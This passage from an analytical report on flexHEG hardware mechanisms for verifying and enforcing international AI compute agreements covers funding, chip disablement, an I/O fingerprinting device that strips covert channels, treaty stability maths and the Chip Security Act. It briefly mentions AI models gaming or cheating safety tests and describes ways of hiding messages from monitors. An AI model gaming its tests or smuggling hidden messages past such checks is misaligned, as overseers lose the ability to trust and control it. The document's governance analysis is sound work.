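| Updates | What if an update is faulty, or someone steals or deletes a key? What if the list of voters can change? | No project |
| Encryption | How much hardware and power would encryption need, and how much delay would it add? | Guarantee processor project |
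| Workload tracking | How can the system track calculations across many chips? | Compute-graph and checking projects |
| Reduced versions | Would a simpler version be faster to deploy? | The roadmap is itself a reduced version |

The roadmap leaves out disablement and updates, which both matter mainly for enforcement. A signed statement can specify which version of the rules it refers to, so owners who only want to prove compliance can install updates when they like. A device can enforce new rules only if it cannot run under the old ones. The roadmap is therefore mainly a plan for verification, though it would produce some parts that enforcement also needs.

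Part II discusses updates outside the roadmap. Each licence could specify the oldest firmware version allowed, and major changes could require more signatures than minor ones. Petrie and Aarne also point out that if owners could return permanently to a minimal ruleset, nobody could fix a security flaw found in that version without the owners' cooperation.

### Funding and progress since 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked applicants to its 2024 grant round for compelling prototypes within 12 months, and was willing to pay extra for speed. It aimed to raise components from technology readiness levels of 2–4 to 6–7. It then expected to distribute $4.1 million, of which Jaan Tallinn provided $2.7 million. The largest recipients were Earendil, with about $1.34 million for two projects, and Amodo Design, with $1.23 million. The University of Southern California was to receive $512,000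 and TamperSec $461,000. Four smaller grants, mostly to universities, made up the rest. At $300,000 per person-year, the whole round would pay for about 14 person-years, far fewer than the roadmap needs.

ARIA paid for the 2025 series, which set out a roadmap but provided no money to carry it out. That year, Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms of all kinds. It preferred firmware and retrofits, and gave priority to narrower tools such as checking where a chip is located. It also considered providing $2 million to $10 million to start a dedicated flexHEG organisation, which would aim to produce working devices within two to three years. Apparently no such organisation had started by around the beginning of 2026, when *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* reported no active flexHEG projects.

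Research on disablement has made some progress. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a BSides Las Vegas talk by a hardware developer with support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, proposed destroying chips with commercial detonators, which cost about $9 each. The abstract describes the method as suitable for immediate deployment, but the results were mixed. Of six tests that used detonators without other explosives, two pulverised the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect, so placement matters a great deal. The experimenters set off the detonators directly and left the link to tamper sensors for future work. Operators would also need permits unless someone could certify a safe container.

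In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) instead proposes an integrated design, with thousands of independent security blocks built into each accelerator. An attacker would have to defeat many separate controls. Petrie estimates the cost at less than 1% for a chip the size of an H100. The design would be much more secure than the firmware off-switch he had previously proposed as the fastest option, but it has to wait for a new generation of chips.

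Commercial development has helped most with encryption, since Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks now encrypt the links between GPUs. The question of trust in the guarantee processor is harder. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey that found no single technique sufficient to verify a chip against a highly capable adversary. They try to avoid the problem with a device on the connections between a data centre and the outside world:

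1. The device removes possible hiding places for secret messages, such as the timing of packets and optional fields in their headers.
2. It computes a hash of the remaining data and sends only the hash to the verifier. A passive optical splitter lets the data centre's owner confirm that nothing else leaves.
3. The owner stores the original data. If the verifier later asks for some of it, the owner sends it to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hash and the declared workload.

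Some header fields must contain random numbers, and whoever chooses them could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to its numbers before revealing them, and the device combines the two sets. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The system would make it harder to get the results of a forbidden computation out unnoticed, but it would not prevent the computation itself. It also needs reliable physical monitoring of the data centre. It may well be a faster route to verification than the flexHEG roadmap, but it would not replace a flexHEG for enforcement.

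Engineers have so far examined few of the hardware proposals in the policy literature, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out to assess 20 mechanisms.

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence of a complete flexHEG ready for deployment, or of a funded programme on the scale of the roadmap. Integrated hardware cannot meet the 2027 goal, and a secure retrofit is very unlikely to. If a manufacturer started now, Part II's estimate implies that its new chips would displace older ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. A fully funded retrofit could be ready between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030 if integration went well. AI tools might speed up the software projects, but they would do less to speed up manufacturing or the replacement of old chips. The most realistic option for 2027 is a partial system that combines signed software records with seals, cameras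 and inspections.

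## What the reports conclude about international agreements

States could base two kinds of agreement on flexHEGs. Under a verification agreement, owners can run any computation on their chips, and each state uses signed records to prove that it has kept to the agreed limits. A state that breaks a limit or stops supplying proof risks sanctions and the collapse of the agreement. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden computations. For example, they might block any training run above a certain size unless the model had passed specified safety checks. The partial system that could be ready by 2027 would support only verification agreements.

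The main advantage of a ruleset is that no state can leave the agreement suddenly, because no state can change the rules alone. A state that wanted to leave would have to start making chips without flexHEGs, which would give its rivals time to react.

But a ruleset can fail for one side only. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a flaw, uses it to free its own chips from the rules, and then withholds its signature from every later update. The rules still bind its rivals, who can't change them without that signature. Under a verification agreement, the rivals could drop their own limits as soon as they noticed the cheating. However, everyone would already have a lot of unrestricted computing power, so a collapse of the agreement could start a very fast race. On balance, Aarne and Petrie expect verification to be more stable. They also suggest a mixture in which rules prohibit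 the most dangerous training and states share evaluation results for other powerful models.

### Who could change the rules

In Part III, Aarne and Petrie move away from the interim report's k-of-n signatures and prefer to require signatures from every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs. They worry that under k-of-n voting, a coalition could pass a rule aimed at one country, such as a speed limit on a chip that mainly that country uses. A state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a rule alone, which is four if there are ten votes and seven are needed to pass it. (Part III gives n − k, or three, but the other seven votes would then be enough to pass the rule.) Major states would probably insist on a veto anyway. Under unanimity, though, the approver least worried about a risk decides whether there is a rule against it.

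Each update would expire, and a device without a valid update would lock, so one approver could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose letting a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version.

If three states agree on stricter rules but one signature is enough to extend the old ones, a state could secretly extend them and keep using them in a hidden data centre, where the chips can't detect that a newer version exists. If an extension needs two signatures, two of the states can refuse to sign and make demands of the third. A possible remedy is to keep each state's signing key inside a device that numbers its signatures and can't issue two that conflict, but nobody has worked out the details.

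Operating licences allow control over individual users. Petrie and colleagues write in Part I that refusing to renew a chip's licence is the only reliable way to turn it off remotely, because an owner can block any "stop" message before it reaches the chip. Licences would also help when a government claims to have lost chips that it has really moved to a secret site. If it could prove that nobody had issued licences for those chips, other states would know they weren't running.

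Such powers make a guaranteed minimum attractive to owners. Under a baseline ruleset, a chip whose rules or licence had expired could still run any computation in a small cluster, along with larger workloads that authorities had permanently approved. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. The drawback is that nobody could reliably fix the baseline's flaws. If owners found a way to link many small clusters into a large one, they could keep doing it, and a model approved as safe would stay approved even if it later proved dangerous. This drawback is hard to remove, because a baseline that others could change over the owner's objection would no longer protect the owner.

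Petrie and colleagues proposed this safeguard in 2024. By 2025 they considered it technically very challenging, and Aarne and Petrie suggest adding it only after the first versions.

### From automatic rules to voluntary commitments

Dalrymple's original concept was for every chip to automatically enforce a ruleset that several states had agreed on, without reporting to any authority. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, see technical problems with automatic checks and with restricting future updates, and they also see political obstacles. States might see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. Even if the technology could rule out abusive updates in advance, the people in charge of the rules might not choose to restrict themselves in this way.

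Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to keep the spirit of the original idea is to drop forced updates. Owners would choose what to prove and could also make binding commitments. For example, two rival developers might each lock their chips to a training limit for six months. Neither could undo its lock early, and each could verify the other's. So that neither had to commit all its chips first, they could take turns committing a small share at a time. They could also promise to renew well before the lock expired, so that a missed renewal would serve as a warning.

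This is a large retreat from the 2024 position. A voluntary commitment can bind a developer that later changes its mind, but not one that never wanted to commit. A government could still compel its companies to report, although the chip itself would not force them to.

### What states could use flexHEGs for

Aarne and Petrie discuss four problems. For each problem, states could put flexHEGs on only the chips of greatest concern or on all new data-centre AI chips.

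| Problem | Use of verification | What enforcement could add | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Check that exported chips are where they should be | Disable smuggled chips | Intent is not visible to a chip |
| Loss of control of AI | Prove how developers trained and tested a model | Stop training at a limit; keep weights on approved chips | Developers may train models to game the tests |
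| Unsafe military AI | Prove that a drone needs human approval | Keep that restriction in force later | An army could swap the chip in a war |
| Shifts in the balance of power | Prove compliance with caps on training | Give rivals a veto over large training runs | The leading state gives up an advantage |

FlexHEGs are probably best suited to agreements on loss of control, because much of the evidence comes from inside the data centre. States could use what Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting to show that they have not carried out a large secret training run. Suppose a data centre can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, and signed records account for 97% of that as harmless work or idle time. Any secret training run there used at most 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that month. This method does not cover data centres that the state has not declared.

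Some uses would need very few devices. A handful of trusted chips could test finished models without checking how the developer trained them. Signed records could also help a developer warn rivals that its model had tried to cheat its safety tests, since they might otherwise suspect the warning was a trick to slow them down.

Preserving the balance of power is much harder. A leading state could agree to caps, or let other states run its models on sealed chips from which nobody could copy the weights. It would probably prefer to keep its lead and offer a "sovereignty guarantee", a promise that its AI won't threaten other countries, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. But verifying that promise could mean monitoring the state's entire research system for technologies nobody has yet thought of. Lagging states would do better to demand caps early, since their bargaining power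 shrinks as the leader pulls ahead. Aarne and Petrie admit that both kinds of guarantee are speculative.

### Would states keep to an agreement?

An appendix to Part III contains a simple game-theoretic model. Two rival blocs have an agreement, and each can either keep to it or secretly defect. Once the other side discovers a defection, it abandons the limits too, and a race begins. The payoffs are:

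- keeping the agreement: 1
- winning the race: W
- losing the race, or a catastrophe that harms both sides: 0

Let p be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first defector wins if it doesn't. The agreement is stable when defecting is worth less than staying in:

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie take W = 1.5 and p = 10% as their example. Defecting is then worth 1.35q, so the agreement is stable if q is below 74%. Faster detection lowers q by giving the defector less of a head start.

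The summaries in Part I and in the main text of Part III misstate this condition slightly. They allow a 75% chance of winning, which puts the result just over the limit of 1 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.01). They also give the value of winning as "≥1.5", when the appendix correctly has ≤1.5, since a bigger prize makes defection more tempting. However, the appendix wrongly states that cooperation is stable regardless of q if p is above 1/W. The formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W, which is 33% rather than 67% when W = 1.5.

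The highest stable value of q depends on the other two assumptions like this:

| Value of winning (W) | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 33% | 37% | 48% |

In an even race, the first defector has about a 50% chance of winning even if the other side reacts at once. If the value of winning, W, is 1.5, the agreement can therefore be stable with no risk of catastrophe, but if W is 3, even a 30% risk isn't enough to make it stable. W matters most to the result and has the least evidence behind it. Aarne and Petrie say that W would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. They choose 1.5 as a compromise between such a state and one that mostly wants to keep what it has. At W = 10, an agreement with instant detection would need a catastrophe risk above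 80% to be stable.

The reports cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They argue that an uncoordinated race would carry a higher risk. This may be right, but the model depends on what governments believe about the risk, and a survey of researchers is weak evidence of that.

In their model, Aarne and Petrie also assume that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to 61%.

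A state that is ahead has less reason to join. With an 80% chance of winning and the same W and p, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, so it would stay out. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if concessions from the other side made the agreement worth more than 1.08.

The case for verification over a ruleset depends mainly on q, which is lower when rivals can immediately drop their own limits. The main exception would be a technology that could give a decisive advantage within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find particularly plausible in 2025.

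### Objections and limits

A worldwide system for controlling computation could be abused. Aarne and Petrie reply that verification is always a deliberate act by owners, who know what they are proving and can refuse an unlawful demand. They keep two safeguards from the interim report, limiting enforcement to specialised AI chips and requiring joint approval of rules. They add that governments convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology would impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that flexHEGs could make it more private.

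These replies are incomplete. The right to refuse offers little protection when the agreement depends on punishing those who refuse. Requiring several states to sign protects them from each other, but it doesn't protect citizens from a rule that all the governments support. A ban on certain kinds of future rules would help, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can define abuse precisely enough.

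To address sovereignty, the reports propose giving major states a veto and letting smaller states act together as one approver. The smaller states would still be much weaker. A country that makes its own chips can also gradually leave a ruleset agreement by making new ones, an option that countries importing their chips don't have.

Many chips would also be outside the system. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing AI chips, registers of data centres and factories, and random inspections. Intelligence agencies would look for secret sites. Consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt, since nobody could quietly buy enough of them for frontier training. Inspectors would also test about one in every thousand new flexHEG devices in detail. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be:

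1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For 100 devices, the chance of detection would be only about 10%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a planned secret training cluster than the planned theft of one model, which may take a single device.

As algorithms improve, small clusters outside the system will be able to train more capable models. Aarne and Petrie answer that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can use better AI for defence. But weaker models can still do harm, so the argument works only where defence can keep up with attack, which is far from certain for biological weapons.

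The last problem is determining a user's intent. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same on the chip whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues would rely on inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence for context. A trusted third party could also vouch for users, but it would then have considerable power over who could use the chips. That would make it much like the arbitrator that flexHEGs were supposed to replace.

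### From export controls to a treaty

Petrie and colleagues expect other steps to come before any treaty. In their sketch, companies first adopt better chip security to protect their models from theft. The United States then requires similar protection for some exported chips, which provides experience with the technology. Later, perhaps after a serious AI incident, major powers extend these imperfect systems to the leading developers' data centres while they work on a design they can all trust.

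The sketch relied on the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule of January 2025. From 2026, the rule would have required strong security at certain foreign data centres that held controlled models, including protection against rogue employees with physical access. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the US Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework, which had been the closest thing to a legal requirement for flexHEG-like security.

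Its closest successor is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced the same month to detect smuggling of AI chips. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose location checks by signal ("pings") or on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so smugglers could prepare for them. Part III's inspections are random, which makes them harder to prepare for.

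Location checks time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in a bill cosponsored by Representative Bill Foster "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), but Foster has nothing from Nvidia in writing.

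As of early December 2026, the bill is not law, but it may be soon. In November it was one of three chip bills being considered for the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking chair Tim Scott backed a set of chip measures for that bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. The Chip Security Act is presumably among them, but only the final text will confirm this.

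The Act would be a small step towards verification but wouldn't bring enforced rules any closer. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the bill's supporters, describes one clause as prohibiting kill switches and geofencing, but the quoted text says only that the bill may not be read as requiring them. Opponents argue that even location checks would give attackers new ways in, for example in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. A similar worry applies to flexHEGs, which would have far deeper access to the chip.

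This route is also politically difficult because both sides have to trust the device, and China would find that harder if it first encountered the technology as an American tool for denying it chips. One of the three bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. During that time, the US could use export conditions to require verification only on the older Nvidia chips still allowed into China. The Chinese government would have to agree separately to put it on Chinese-made chips.
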